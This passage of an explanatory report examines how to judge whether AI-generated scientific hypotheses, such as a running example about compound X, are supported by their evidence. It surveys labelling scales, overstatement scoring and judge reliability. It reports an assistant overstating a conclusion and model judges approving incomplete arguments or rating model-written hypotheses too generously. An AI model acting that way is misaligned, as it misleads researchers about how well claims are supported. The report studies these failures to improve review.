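and the later probabilities can be higher or lower than 0.8. Suppose the evidence for all three links comes from one strain of mice, and the probability that this strain is a good model of the human disease is 0.9. If it is, each link holds with a probability of 8/9, independently of the others. If it isn't, none of them holds. Each link then still has a probability of 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, but the probability of all three is 0.9 × (8/9)³, or 0.63. The links tend to stand or fall together, which makes the chain as a whole more likely to hold.

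A condition that makes one link more likely to hold can also make another less likely. A higher dose makes compound X more likely to lower protein P, but makes patients less likely to tolerate it. Without any assumption about how the links depend on each other, three links that each have a probability of 0.8 give the whole chain a probability somewhere between 0.4, if no two links ever fail together, and 0.8, if all three always fail together.

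This is the probability that the argument holds, which is not quite the probability that the hypothesis is true. Compound X might help patients in a way unrelated to protein P, or it might lower protein P as hoped but do harm in some other way.

A second line of argument can raise the probability. Two independent chains at 0.51 each give a probability of 1 − 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.76 that at least one holds. But the second chain has to rest on different evidence. Wei and colleagues tell their model not to count repeated evidence as independent confirmation. For instance, a paper and a review that describes the same experiment count only once. Swanson's three changes in the blood, which look like separate routes from fish oil to Raynaud's, would not be fully independent if the evidence for them came from the same patients taking the same capsules.

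The result also depends on whether the calculation includes the bridging claims. Suppose a reader is 95% sure of each of the three original premises about compound X. If the premises are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.86. But if each of the two bridging claims has only a 50% chance of being true when the premises are true, the probability that all the premises and bridging claims are true is 0.86 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.21.

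These probabilities are guesses, and no method described here gives better ones, but they still help in deciding what to check next. Making all three premises certain would raise the result only from 0.21 to 0.25, whereas evidence that raised one bridging claim from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.39.

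## Telling a fair inference from an overstatement

Every hypothesis contains a step that its sources do not state, so such a step is not in itself an error. The reader has to judge how strongly the evidence supports the step, and whether the hypothesis is worded more strongly than the evidence justifies.

### Kinds of support

The labels "supported" and "unsupported" are too coarse to separate a fair inference from an overstatement. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) shows why with a one-sentence source, "The cat sat on the mat." If someone asks what the cat sat on, the answer can quote the source. If someone asks whether the cat is able to sit, the answer is a deduction. If someone asks whether an animal sat on the mat, "yes" depends on the added assumption that a cat is an animal. All three answers count as supported, but the reader has to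 check a quotation in the first, a deduction in the second and an added assumption in the third.

An added assumption can be easy to miss. Sarkar and colleagues asked four commercial systems for the revenue of an invented company, whose report gave a figure for "total revenue". All four answers were plausibly grounded, but one called the figure simply "revenue", although the user might not have meant total revenue. Answering "Is the company doing well?" requires a bigger assumption, because the report contains no standard for doing well.

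For compound X, suppose the cell study contains the sentence "Compound X lowered protein P in cultured cells." It can support other statements in at least five ways:

| Kind of support | Statement | What the reader must also accept |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "Compound X lowered protein P in cultured cells." | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | Cultured cells had less of protein P after treatment with compound X. | The two wordings mean the same |
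| Deduction | Something can lower protein P in cultured cells. | Nothing beyond logic |
| Induction | Compound X will lower protein P the next time someone tries it on such cells. | The experiment was typical |
| Support with an added assumption | Compound X lowers protein P in patients. | Patients respond as the cells did |

A deduction is a case of entailment, but the statements in the last two rows can be false even if the study is entirely correct.

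Sarkar and colleagues propose to develop such a list but have not yet tested one. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a shorter list in *GenProve*. They asked language models to answer questions from documents and to label how each source sentence supported the answer, as quotation, compression (a summary) or inference. Models were much better at quotation than at the other two. The best model, which was trained for the task, reached an F1 of only 51 out of 100 for naming both the right sentence and the right label. The 14 other models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old.

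Even a correct "inference" label would not show whether the inference is fair. *VisProve* (2026) uses the same three labels for evidence in figures and tables, and it instructs the labelling model to treat the answer as already verified. Adding two numbers from a table counts as an inference under these rules. Extending a result from cultured cells to patients in a hypothesis also counts as one, but it is far riskier.

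### The rule behind the step

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described a way to examine the step from evidence to claim. In his model of argument, the evidence is the *grounds*, and the rule that justifies the step is the *warrant*. An argument may also have *backing*, which is evidence for the warrant, a *qualifier* such as "probably", and a *rebuttal*, which states when the claim would fail.

In the compound X example, the claim is that compound X treats the disease, and the grounds are the three premises. The argument relies on two warrants, one for each bridging claim:

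- Warrant 1: If a compound lowers a protein in cultured cells, it also lowers that protein in patients.
- Warrant 2: If patients with more of a protein are sicker, and blocking the protein helps mice, then lowering it helps patients.

The bridging claims are about compound X and protein P, whereas the warrants are about compounds and proteins in general, which makes the warrants easier to check. There may be evidence about other compounds even though nobody has given compound X to patients. Suppose 20 similar compounds lowered protein P in the same kind of cells, and 16 of them later did so in patients. This record would be backing for the first warrant, and it would justify writing that compound X *probably* lowers protein P in patients. If only two of the 20 had done so, "probably" would be an overstatement. Without any record, the reader has little reason to go beyond "might".

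Neither warrant always holds, since many drugs that worked in cells and mice have failed in patients. The assistant's unqualified conclusion therefore overstates the evidence, but a qualified one could be fair. An inference is fair if its warrant is reliable enough to support how strongly the conclusion is worded.

### Three scales compared

Several groups have devised scales for marking claims against evidence. The earliest of the three compared here is AttrScore, which Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, designed for search engines that write answers with citations. It compares a statement with a single reference:

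- Attributable: the reference fully supports the statement.
- Extrapolatory: the reference doesn't contain enough information to confirm the statement.
- Contradictory: the statement contradicts the reference.

One example answer gave Germany's 2020 unemployment rate as 4.31%, but the cited page gave 3.81%, so it was contradictory. The three labels correspond to supported, not established and refuted. Models of the time often mistook contradictions for support. GPT-4 was about 85% accurate overall on answers from Microsoft's Bing, but its F1 for contradictions was only 45 when given no examples.

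The label "extrapolatory" is a problem for hypotheses because it covers both careful and wild guesses. Later researchers adapted the labels. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) uses four labels, separating insufficient references from irrelevant ones, while *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) merges extrapolatory and contradictory into "not attributable".

*SciForge* (2026) describes a research workbench from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that can audit the claims in a manuscript. It has five labels:

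- Supported: the evidence is there, and the wording matches its scope.
- Fragile: the evidence exists but depends on narrow conditions.
- Unsupported: the claim exceeds the current evidence.
- Needs narrowing: the claim can stand with a tighter scope.
- Needs experiment: the claim requires new analysis or validation.

The SciForge team tried the audit on one manuscript, using objections it expected reviewers to raise. The team has not validated the audit against real peer review.

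The third scale is the only one made for hypotheses. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, had AI agents study *circuits*, which are groups of components inside a language model that together perform a task. An agent observed how a component behaved and then proposed what it does. One of the researchers rated whether each hypothesis followed from the observation:

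- 2: The observation fully supports the hypothesis. For example, a component's output differed in size between the letter x and other letters, and the agent proposed that it detects x.
- 1: The observation supports part of the hypothesis, but the agent added details. For example, a component was highly active, mainly through a few of its neurons, and the agent proposed that it detects spam by combining information from earlier words.
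- 0: The hypothesis contradicts or ignores the observation. For example, the activity of a component's neurons depended on their position in the sequence, and the agent proposed that the component transforms each item separately.

The first example gets full marks even though the observation does not entail the hypothesis. A component could respond differently to x for some other reason. "Fully supported" is therefore a looser standard here than "attributable" is in AttrScore, and it allows a fair inference.

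Khan and colleagues score grounding separately from correctness. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each averaged 1.94 out of 2 for grounding on 17 components, but their final descriptions earned only 46% to 59% of the available points for correctness across the full benchmark of 163 components. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the samples differ and the agents tested and sometimes revised their hypotheses in between. Still, good grounding at the start did not guarantee a correct explanation at the end.

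Applied to compound X, the three scales give roughly these results:

| Statement | AttrScore | SciForge | Circuit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound X lowers protein P in cultured cells. | Attributable | Supported | 2 |
| Blocking protein P helps mice. (The experimental condition is missing.) | Extrapolatory | Fragile or needs narrowing | 1 |
| Compound X is worth testing against this disease. | Extrapolatory | Supported | 2 |
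| The literature supports compound X as a treatment for this disease. | Extrapolatory | Unsupported, needs narrowing or needs experiment | 1 |

The three schemes disagree most about the third statement. AttrScore gives it the same label as the overstated conclusion below it, partly because none of the three papers contains enough information on its own. The circuit scale separates these two statements, but it scores both the conclusion and the statement about mice as 1, although the missing condition in the mouse statement is a much smaller fault than the conclusion's lack of a trial in patients. SciForge's labels show what kind of fault a claim has, but three of them fit the conclusion because some labels describe the problem and others the remedy. Two careful people could therefore choose different labels while agreeing about the evidence.

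### Measuring overstatement by degrees

A scale with a few labels also doesn't show how far a claim goes beyond its evidence. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores this on a continuous scale from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The dataset has 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers, 659 from ICLR and 213 from NeurIPS. It includes only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score, to reduce the influence of individual taste.

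Eight language models prepared the data in three stages:

1. They picked out the sentences in which authors state their own contributions, and decided by majority vote.
2. They searched the rest of the paper for text, tables and figures that support each claim.
3. Each model scored the claim against this evidence, first on its own and then again with each of the paper's peer reviews. This produced about 25 scores for each claim in the training set. For the test set, the average served as the correct answer.

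Reading the reviews raised the scores by only 0.028 on average, but it raised most of the low scores and lowered most of the high ones. James and colleagues interpret this as better calibration. Some of it could be chance, because scores that are unusually high or low partly by accident tend to move towards the middle when measured again. The models also agreed more with each other after reading the reviews, which is better evidence that the reviews were useful, though this may be partly because they had all read the same criticisms. The scores also agreed reasonably well with those of two human raters in a small check.

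James and colleagues then tested how well other models could do the two main tasks, finding the evidence and scoring the claim.

Programs called *rerankers*, which sorted passages by how likely they were to support a claim, had difficulty finding the evidence. The measure was mean average precision, which reaches 100 if every supporting passage comes before every other one. The best program without special training scored 47.6, and the best after training scored 54.2. Sorting the passages at random would already score roughly 44, because an average claim in the test set has about 58 candidate passages, of which about 23 count as support. A score for overstatement depends on this step, because a claim will look overstated if the program has missed its best evidence.

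For the scores themselves, the main measure was the concordance correlation coefficient. If x stands for a model's scores and y for the correct ones, it is

concordance = 2 × covariance(x, y) / (variance(x) + variance(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

Concordance equals 1 only if the two sets of scores are identical. A constant error lowers it but doesn't affect ordinary correlation. For example, if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 and a model scored every claim exactly 0.2 too high, its correlation with the correct scores would be 1, but its concordance would be 0.67.

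| Model | Concordance | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no special training | 0.493 | 0.204 |
| Ovis2-34B, no special training | 0.493 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no special training | 0.323 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text | 0.529 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text and images | 0.578 | 0.153 |

After training, a small open model outperformed much larger ones, and adding figures and tables improved its results further. Its average error of 0.153 is still large for judging a single claim. If the correct score is 0.40, a typical prediction would be about 0.25 or 0.55. The score is more useful for choosing which claims in a long paper to read first, and James and colleagues advise treating a high score as a prompt for human review. The scores treated as correct come from a panel of language models, one of them a larger relative of the trained model, so the test measures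 how closely the trained model matches their scores.

In the clearest illustration, a case study, James and colleagues kept the evidence fixed and changed only the claim. The evidence came from a paper that one of them co-wrote about *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. During training, the embeddings moved towards the origin, the point where every number is zero.

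| Claim, in shortened form | Score |
|---|---|
| We formally prove that training makes the embeddings converge at the origin. | 0.85 |
| The embeddings consistently move inward, which clarifies under-represented regions. | 0.6 |
| The embeddings move towards the origin, and more areas are now better defined. | 0.2 |
| Our observations suggest that movement towards the origin is one of several processes at work. | 0.1 |

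The scores fall as the claims get weaker, as they should. But the four claims differ in content as well as tone. The paper contained measurements and plots but no proof, so "formally prove" misdescribes it.

Strong words are a useful warning sign of overstatement. In the full data, claims that were more overstated had more words such as "will", "guaranteed", "fully" and "exactly", though slightly fewer such as "show" and "demonstrate". But a claim can be too strong without any of these words. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) defines overclaiming as overstating the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a claim. For example, "Compound X might help everyone with this disease" is far too broad in scope, even though "might" makes it sound cautious.

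### From an author's claims to a hypothesis

RIGOURATE compares authors' claims with results in the same paper. A hypothesis drawn from other people's papers differs in ways that affect the method:

- The evidence has no clear boundary. For an author's claim, the checker can read the whole paper. For a hypothesis, the decisive evidence may be in a paper that the assistant never retrieved, and it may contradict the hypothesis outright.
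- The findings come from different studies. Within one paper, the experiments often share their materials and methods. Across several papers, a checker has to compare study contexts as well as wording.
- Nobody has reviewed the inference. Peer reviews of the three papers might criticise the cell experiment or the mouse experiment, but no reviewer considered what the results jointly suggest about compound X.
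- The sources may themselves overstate. If an abstract claims too much and the assistant repeats it accurately, the assistant's premise is faithful to the abstract and still too strong.
- A hypothesis is supposed to go beyond its evidence. RIGOURATE's scoring instructions count "insufficient experiments" as grounds for a higher score. This is fair for a claimed result, but a new hypothesis will nearly always lack experiments. A checker would have to penalise it only for being worded as a result.

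RIGOURATE could thus be more useful for checking the premises, one paper at a time, than for checking the hypothesis. Even then, it would probably need new training data for biology or medicine, because it was trained only on machine-learning papers.

### How many labels are worth having

Sarkar and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own proposal to classify support by the assumptions it needs. Almost any inference can be said to depend on a tacit premise. Even the finding that compound X lowers protein P in cultured cells assumes that the bottle contained compound X, that the instrument measured protein P correctly, and that the researchers reported their results honestly. Even after a warrant is written down, someone can always ask what justifies applying it in this case, so the task of labeling every assumption would never end.

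Sarkar and colleagues reply that a label is worth having only if trained annotators can reliably tell it from the others and the distinction matters for what people do with it. The assumption about the bottle fails the second condition, since it applies equally to every laboratory study and gives the reader no reason to treat this one differently. The assumption that patients respond like cultured cells meets both conditions, because a reader can recognise it in the argument and look for a study that measured protein P in patients.

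The same tests can also remove distinctions. Quotation and paraphrase probably don't need separate labels in a hypothesis, because a reader would check both by opening the passage. Merging "extrapolatory" with "contradictory" makes sense for someone who only wants to count bad citations, but not for someone choosing an experiment.

The reply is convincing as a rule for designing labels, but it is an open question whether a good set of labels exists. The most useful distinction is between reasonable and unreasonable assumptions, and annotators might apply it less consistently than any other.

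### One conclusion at three strengths

A reader can also work out what evidence a claim's wording would need. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) arranges claims on a seven-level ladder. At the bottom, "AI proposed a possible mechanism" requires only that the idea is plausible and consistent with the literature. At the top, a claim that a finding can support a drug requires evidence of safety and efficacy. The ladder is a conceptual proposal, and each field would have to decide how much evidence is enough at each level.

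The assistant's conclusion about compound X could take these forms:

| Strength | Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | "Compound X is a candidate for testing against this disease. It lowers protein P in cultured cells, and blocking protein P helped mice under one condition. We found no study of its effect on protein P in patients." | The premises about cells and mice, and a search for studies in patients |
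| Moderate | "Compound X lowers protein P in patients and may slow this disease." | A controlled study in patients that measures protein P at a dose they can tolerate, and some reason to think that lowering it helps |
| Strong | "Compound X is an effective treatment for this disease." | Randomised trials in patients that measure the disease itself and the harms, with results that hold up when others repeat them |

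The three premises justify only the weak version. The original sentence, "The literature supports compound X as a treatment for this disease", would need the evidence in the last row.

The strong version does not depend on protein P. If good trials showed that patients improved, compound X would be an effective treatment even if it worked in some other way. "Compound X treats this disease *by lowering protein P*" is a further claim, and trials that measured only symptoms would not establish it. The fish-oil trial similarly left open whether fish oil worked through the blood changes Swanson described.

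Finally, Li points out that a title, abstract or figure can imply a stronger claim than the text makes. If the assistant put the weak version under the heading "A new treatment for this disease", many readers would believe the strong version even though each sentence below the heading was fair.

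## How reliably human reviewers and model judges find unsupported steps

Every check described so far depends on a person or a model to decide whether the evidence supports a claim. Studies usually measure agreement between these decisions rather than their accuracy, because agreement is easier to measure. But two reviewers can agree because both overlooked the same missing premise.

### How well people agree

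These figures come from studies that earlier sections discussed for other reasons:

| Study | Comparison | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasu and colleagues | Experts and a language model's majority votes | Whether one paper builds on another (50 samples) | 62.74%, kappa 0.429 |
| James and colleagues | Two human raters and model scores | How far a claim overstates its evidence (30 claims per rater) | alpha 0.62 |
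| Xiong and colleagues | Two experts | Which of two hypotheses is more likely to be true (54 pairs) | 80% |
| Wei and colleagues | Three human reviewers | Quality of single answers (456 answers) | alpha 0.836 |
| Wei and colleagues | Human averages and a model judge's averages | Quality of 12 systems on 24 questions | r = 0.958 |

The numbers are not on the same scale. A percentage looks better than it is, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

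kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Vasu and colleagues report both percentage agreement and kappa, which together imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 35% of the samples. Xiong and colleagues report only a percentage, but with two options chance agreement is about 50%, so their 80% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and the version in the table gives large disagreements more weight than small ones.

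None of the figures measures how often a reviewer finds an unsupported step. James and colleagues' raters compared wording with evidence, but the 0.62 measures their agreement with the model scores, not with each other. The most relevant figure is probably from Singha Roy and colleagues' study of smoothed claims, in which a human rater confirmed 62% of the flagged claims.

Experts agree even less when they rate whole research ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalyses expert ratings of 98 research proposals, most of which had two or three ratings. The reanalysis split each proposal's ratings at random into two groups and compared the groups, repeating this 2,000 times. The estimated reliability was 0.415, where 1 means the ratings contain no noise, with a wide 95% interval of 0.113 to 0.605.

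Peer reviewers also miss serious faults. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared human reviews with those of five automated systems on 600 machine-learning papers. Because there is no complete list of a paper's faults, they pooled every fault that any review raised and a model judge confirmed against the manuscript, then counted how many each reviewer found. Automated reviewers could find more of the critical faults than people did, but no system was best on all the qualities tested. Only the human reviewers' scores differed between accepted and rejected papers.

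This pool excludes any fault that every reviewer missed. Bridging steps can be missed this way, because nobody would raise an inference that seems natural to all of a paper's readers.

### Why a high correlation can hide wrong verdicts

Of the figures in the table, the high correlation of 0.958 is the least informative about single verdicts. Wei and colleagues averaged each system's scores over 24 questions before comparing the judge with the human reviewers, which removed most of the information about which answers the judge got wrong.

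A judge can flag the wrong hypotheses even when the number it flags for each system correlates perfectly with the true number. Suppose three systems write ten hypotheses each, and two, five and eight of these contain an unsupported step. If the judge also flags two, five and eight, r is 1. In the worst case, though, it is wrong about four of the first system's hypotheses, all ten of the second's and four of the third's, so it is right about only 12 of 30.

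A correlation over 12 systems also depends heavily on how widely the systems' scores vary. Three had human averages of about 1 or less out of 5. Invalid answers automatically received zero, so agreeing that these systems were weak may have taken little scientific judgement. Without those three, the correlation between the published averages falls from 0.96 to 0.83.

Wei and colleagues warn that the judge and the reviewers are not interchangeable on individual items. Even their average scores can differ a lot. The human reviewers gave Hunyuan-7B, a small open model, 3.48 and ranked it fifth, whereas the judge gave it 2.25, level with the eighth-placed system.

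The judge also had to combine correctness, citations, support by the evidence and respect for the study context into one score. Under its instructions, an unsupported core claim should normally keep the score at 2 or below, but an answer can get a 2 for many other reasons.

The human reviewers in this study gave identical verdicts on whether each of the 456 answers contained a core error. Such agreement is rare among independent reviewers and may mean that the errors were obvious.

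### What model judges do when a premise is missing

A better test uses arguments for which the right verdict is known. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGROUND*, collected 1,625 statements, each with several pieces of evidence that jointly establish it. They then gave models one of four versions of the evidence:

- Complete: all the needed pieces.
- Redundant: all the needed pieces and some irrelevant ones.
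- Incomplete: only some of the needed pieces.
- Uninformative: a random selection that lacks at least one needed piece and contains at least one irrelevant one.

The model had to judge whether the evidence entails the statement. The right answer is yes for the first two versions and no for the others, so guessing would be right half the time.

On EntailmentBank, a collection of simple science facts, the percentages of correct answers were:

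| Verifier | Complete | Redundant | Incomplete | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7 | 99.4 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 97.1 | 34.4 | 54.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 84.1 | 67.9 | 88.8 |
| NLI-xlarge | 87.1 | 87.1 | 79.4 | 88.2 |

Missing evidence affected the models' judgments, but extra evidence hardly did. Claude 3 Sonnet approved five out of six incomplete arguments. NLI-xlarge, a classifier trained specifically to recognise entailment, did better on these arguments than all the language models.

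One of the statements was that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer. The complete evidence was three sentences: the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth, a hemisphere of the earth is a place, and a place in summer has the most sunlight. Claude 3 Sonnet still answered "entailment" when it had only the first sentence, and when it had only three other sentences defining words such as "sunshine".

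These errors make an approval much less informative. GPT-4o approved 97.4% of the complete arguments and 65.6% of the incomplete ones. If half of the arguments it checks are complete, about 60% of its approvals are right. If only one in ten is complete, the share falls to 14%. Hypotheses may be closer to the second case, since most lack evidence for at least one bridging claim.

Some of the errors are excusable. A person would readily supply the missing premise that a hemisphere is a place, and might call the argument complete without it. The approval based on three definitions can't be excused in the same way.

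The models also recognised incomplete sets more often in other material. GPT-4o recognised 75% to 85% of them on claims from Wikipedia and on questions that require facts from several articles. Cheng and colleagues note that the problem is worst in the material with the simplest language. Familiarity may also contribute, because a model is more likely to have learned that summers are sunny than how many votes somebody received in an Iraqi election.

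A stricter judge catches more unsupported steps but also rejects more fair inferences. On the Wikipedia claims, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.2% of the incomplete sets but approved only 44.2% of the complete ones. Cheng and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they added the trained classifier's verdict to the language models' prompts. Longer and more complex prompts did not consistently help either.

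All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't apply to current ones. The method is still useful because anyone can repeat it on a new model.

### Familiar conclusions and shared knowledge

Earlier experiments suggest why models approve incomplete arguments. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked three models whether statements were true, false or unknown. They then replaced each statement's original premise with a random one and asked the models whether the new premise entails the statement. For example, they replaced "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" with "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail the statement that he is a politician from Texas.

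LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were about twice as likely to wrongly label a premise as entailing a conclusion when they already rated the conclusion as true. They seemed to assess whether the conclusion was true instead of whether it followed from the premise. A manual check found that nearly 10% of the random premises entailed the conclusion, so a few of the apparent errors were correct answers.

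McKenna and colleagues also found that names help a model recall what it has learned about a statement, even when the names are irrelevant to the inference. They tested this by replacing real names with other names or with labels such as "location X". The models also leaned towards entailment when the conclusion used more common words than the premise. This shortcut often works, because "sprint" is rarer than "run" and sprinting entails running, but word frequency doesn't establish whether the evidence is sufficient.

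The three models are obsolete, but the incomplete arguments in *INTEGROUND* produced similar behaviour in models that were a year or more newer.

A model judge can overlook a generator's unsupported step when both models were trained on similar articles. Suppose the generator's training data include many articles in which a compound worked in cells and later in patients. When it writes about compound X, it moves from cells to patients without mentioning the step, because that transition is common in those articles. A judge trained on similar articles can accept the sentence as complete for the same reason, although neither model has evidence about compound X in patients. The judge's approval adds little support for the step, since it comes from the same parametric knowledge that produced it.

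This argument applies less to the hypothesis itself. A new hypothesis is not a familiar fact, so a judge should be less tempted to approve it from memory than it was in the summer sunlight example. The risk is greater for the bridging claims and the general rules behind them, such as "what works in cells works in patients", which can be very familiar even when the hypothesis is new.

*Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) argues that a model asked to criticise its own work often approves flawed premises, and that debates between several agents usually have a related weakness because all the agents run on the same underlying model. An agent told to act as the sceptic still has the same training as the others.

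### What thousands of scientists' ratings show

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from James Evans's group at the University of Chicago, is the largest comparison of model judges with scientists. The team invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the research questions in the scientists' own papers. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each set covered a hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and the scientist's willingness to pursue it.

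Three model judges then rated hypotheses by the same rules. No judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any of these questions, so each judge accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' scores.

Retrieval helped only a little. The judge that could search the literature, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, had the highest correlation, but it was still within that limit. Its scores predicted which of two hypotheses the same scientist had rated higher with 55% accuracy for probability, 43% for novelty and 41% for feasibility. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was low partly because model judges often gave both hypotheses nearly the same score.

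The judges rated almost everything as fairly good, whereas scientists gave weak ideas very low scores. Encouraging the judges to use the extremes increased the spread of their ratings by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale. The judges also preferred other models' hypotheses to the authors' own. For novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues found no support for this preference in the scientists' ratings. They warn that a judge and a generator trained on similar data may agree because they share assumptions.

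Some of the weak agreement is probably due to noise in the scientists' own ratings. If ratings have a reliability of R, even a perfect judge's expected correlation with them is at most the square root of R. Using the 0.415 from *Ground, Iterate, Trace* as R gives a ceiling of about 0.64. The 0.415 comes from different people and different proposals, so this ceiling is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 0.35 should be compared with something well below 1. Bao and colleagues also calculated that conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better only 61% of the time. A model they trained on the scientists' ratings correctly predicted biologists' preferences 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the question.

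The scientists rated the ideas in the survey but weren't asked whether particular passages supported a particular inference. The most relevant question was how likely the hypothesis was to be true, and the model judges' ratings agreed most closely with the scientists' on that question. But a scientist may know of an unpublished experiment that makes a well-supported hypothesis unlikely, so a low rating doesn't identify an unsupported step. The scientists also knew that a machine had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their ratings.

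The results are still a reason to be cautious about screening hypotheses with a general score, because a judge that gives nearly every idea a decent mark will seldom reject one that depends on a missing premise.

### The review stage of Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist, which runs on its Gemini models, does more than give a score. It reviews the assumptions behind each hypothesis separately, which makes its design one of the closest to what this problem requires. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of agents that propose, review, rank and revise hypotheses. The reviewer, called the Reflection agent, works in several stages:

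1. An initial review discards obviously flawed or unoriginal hypotheses without searching the literature.
2. A full review searches for relevant articles and examines the assumptions and reasoning.
3. A *deep verification* review splits the hypothesis into assumptions and each assumption into smaller ones. It removes them from their context and checks each one independently.
4. If an assumption is wrong, the agent decides whether the hypothesis depends on it. Errors in less important assumptions go to another agent for correction.

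Further reviews check whether the hypothesis explains earlier observations and go through the proposed mechanism step by step to look for ways it could fail.

For compound X, deep verification should produce the assumption that the compound lowers protein P in patients, and then smaller ones, such as that patients can tolerate an effective dose. Checking each one out of context is sensible because a plausible story then can't make a weak assumption look stronger. But the agent still has to identify the assumption, and if it judges the assumption from parametric knowledge, it may approve a general rule that nobody has tested for this compound. In the published study, every agent ran on Gemini 2.0, so the reviewer had the same training as the agent that generated the hypothesis.

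Gottweis and colleagues compared versions of the system and report that giving the Reflection agent search tools "effectively prevented" hypotheses that seemed novel but were implausible. This supports letting a reviewer search, but the evidence summarised in the article doesn't show how often deep verification catches a faulty inference. A more direct test would be to run the review on hypotheses with known faults and count how many it finds.

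The laboratory results don't show this either. Three of the first five drugs the team tested inhibited leukaemia cells. In a later round without human guidance during generation, one of three drugs, KIRA6, had a clear effect, and the other two did little. Cancer specialists had chosen all of these from the system's top proposals, so they deserve some of the credit. The team also tested only proposals that had survived the review. Nobody can tell whether the review removed bad hypotheses or good ones without testing some of those it rejected.

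Binimetinib, one of the successful drugs, also shows why experiments in cells cannot test a bridging claim about patients. It inhibited most of the leukaemia cell lines at very low concentrations, but an earlier clinical trial had found that on its own it had limited efficacy in patients with a particular form of the disease that had resisted previous treatment. Co-Scientist proposed it for a different group, patients who had not yet been treated, and the cell experiments do not show whether it would help them.

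Google makes a stronger claim to customers in *Gemini for Science*, a page about its experimental research tools. It promises that "claims are deeply verified" in the version built with Co-Scientist. "Verified" here describes a step in the process, not whether the claims are true or whether the evidence supports the inference between them.

### A protocol for reviewing a bridging step

The experiments above suggest a way for both human reviewers and models to review a bridging step with less risk of these errors. Some evidence supports the individual parts of this protocol, but the protocol as a whole is untested.

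1. **Hide the conclusion.** Give the reviewer the premises, with their study contexts, and nothing else. This keeps a familiar or attractive conclusion from influencing how the reviewer reads the evidence. With a model, it also helps to start a new conversation, so that the model cannot see the original argument.
2. **Ask what follows.** The reviewer writes down the strongest conclusion that the premises support and what is still missing. Only then does the reviewer see the hypothesis and list everything it adds.
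3. **Remove one premise and ask again.** Repeat this for each premise, in a new conversation each time if the reviewer is a model. The conclusion should become weaker whenever the premise was necessary.
4. **Use a second reviewer.** The two work separately and compare their answers only at the end. They settle disagreements by going back to the passages, not by voting.

The test is whether a reviewer, once shown the hypothesis, can reach it from the premises without adding a claim that needs its own evidence. A reviewer who does not think of the hypothesis in step 2 has not refuted it, since many doctors could have read about fish oil or about Raynaud's without thinking of Swanson's idea.

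For compound X, a careful reviewer would probably write in step 2 that the compound is worth testing and that its effect in patients is unknown. The assistant's conclusion, that the literature supports it as a treatment, clearly adds something. Step 3 should then give these results:

| Premise removed | What the remaining evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Compound X lowers protein P in cultured cells | Nothing about compound X, which the other two premises don't mention |
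| Patients who have more of protein P are sicker | A reason to test compound X in mice, with no evidence connecting protein P to the disease in patients |
| Blocking protein P helps mice | Only a correlation between protein P and illness, so no evidence that lowering it would help |

The first row is the most informative test. If a model still concludes that compound X may treat the disease after the only premise about compound X is removed, it must be getting the idea from somewhere other than the premises. If removing one of the other premises doesn't change the answer, that premise may be redundant, or the reviewer may never have used it.

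McKenna and colleagues found that names help models recall what they know, so replacing real names with letters can make the test stricter. But it also keeps the reviewer from using legitimate knowledge, such as the fact that a compound is poisonous. It is therefore best to review once with letters and once with the real names, and to look up any fact that changes the verdict.

The choice of the second reviewer matters more than the number of reviewers. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a share m of the unsupported steps, and let c be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

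m² + c × m × (1 − m)

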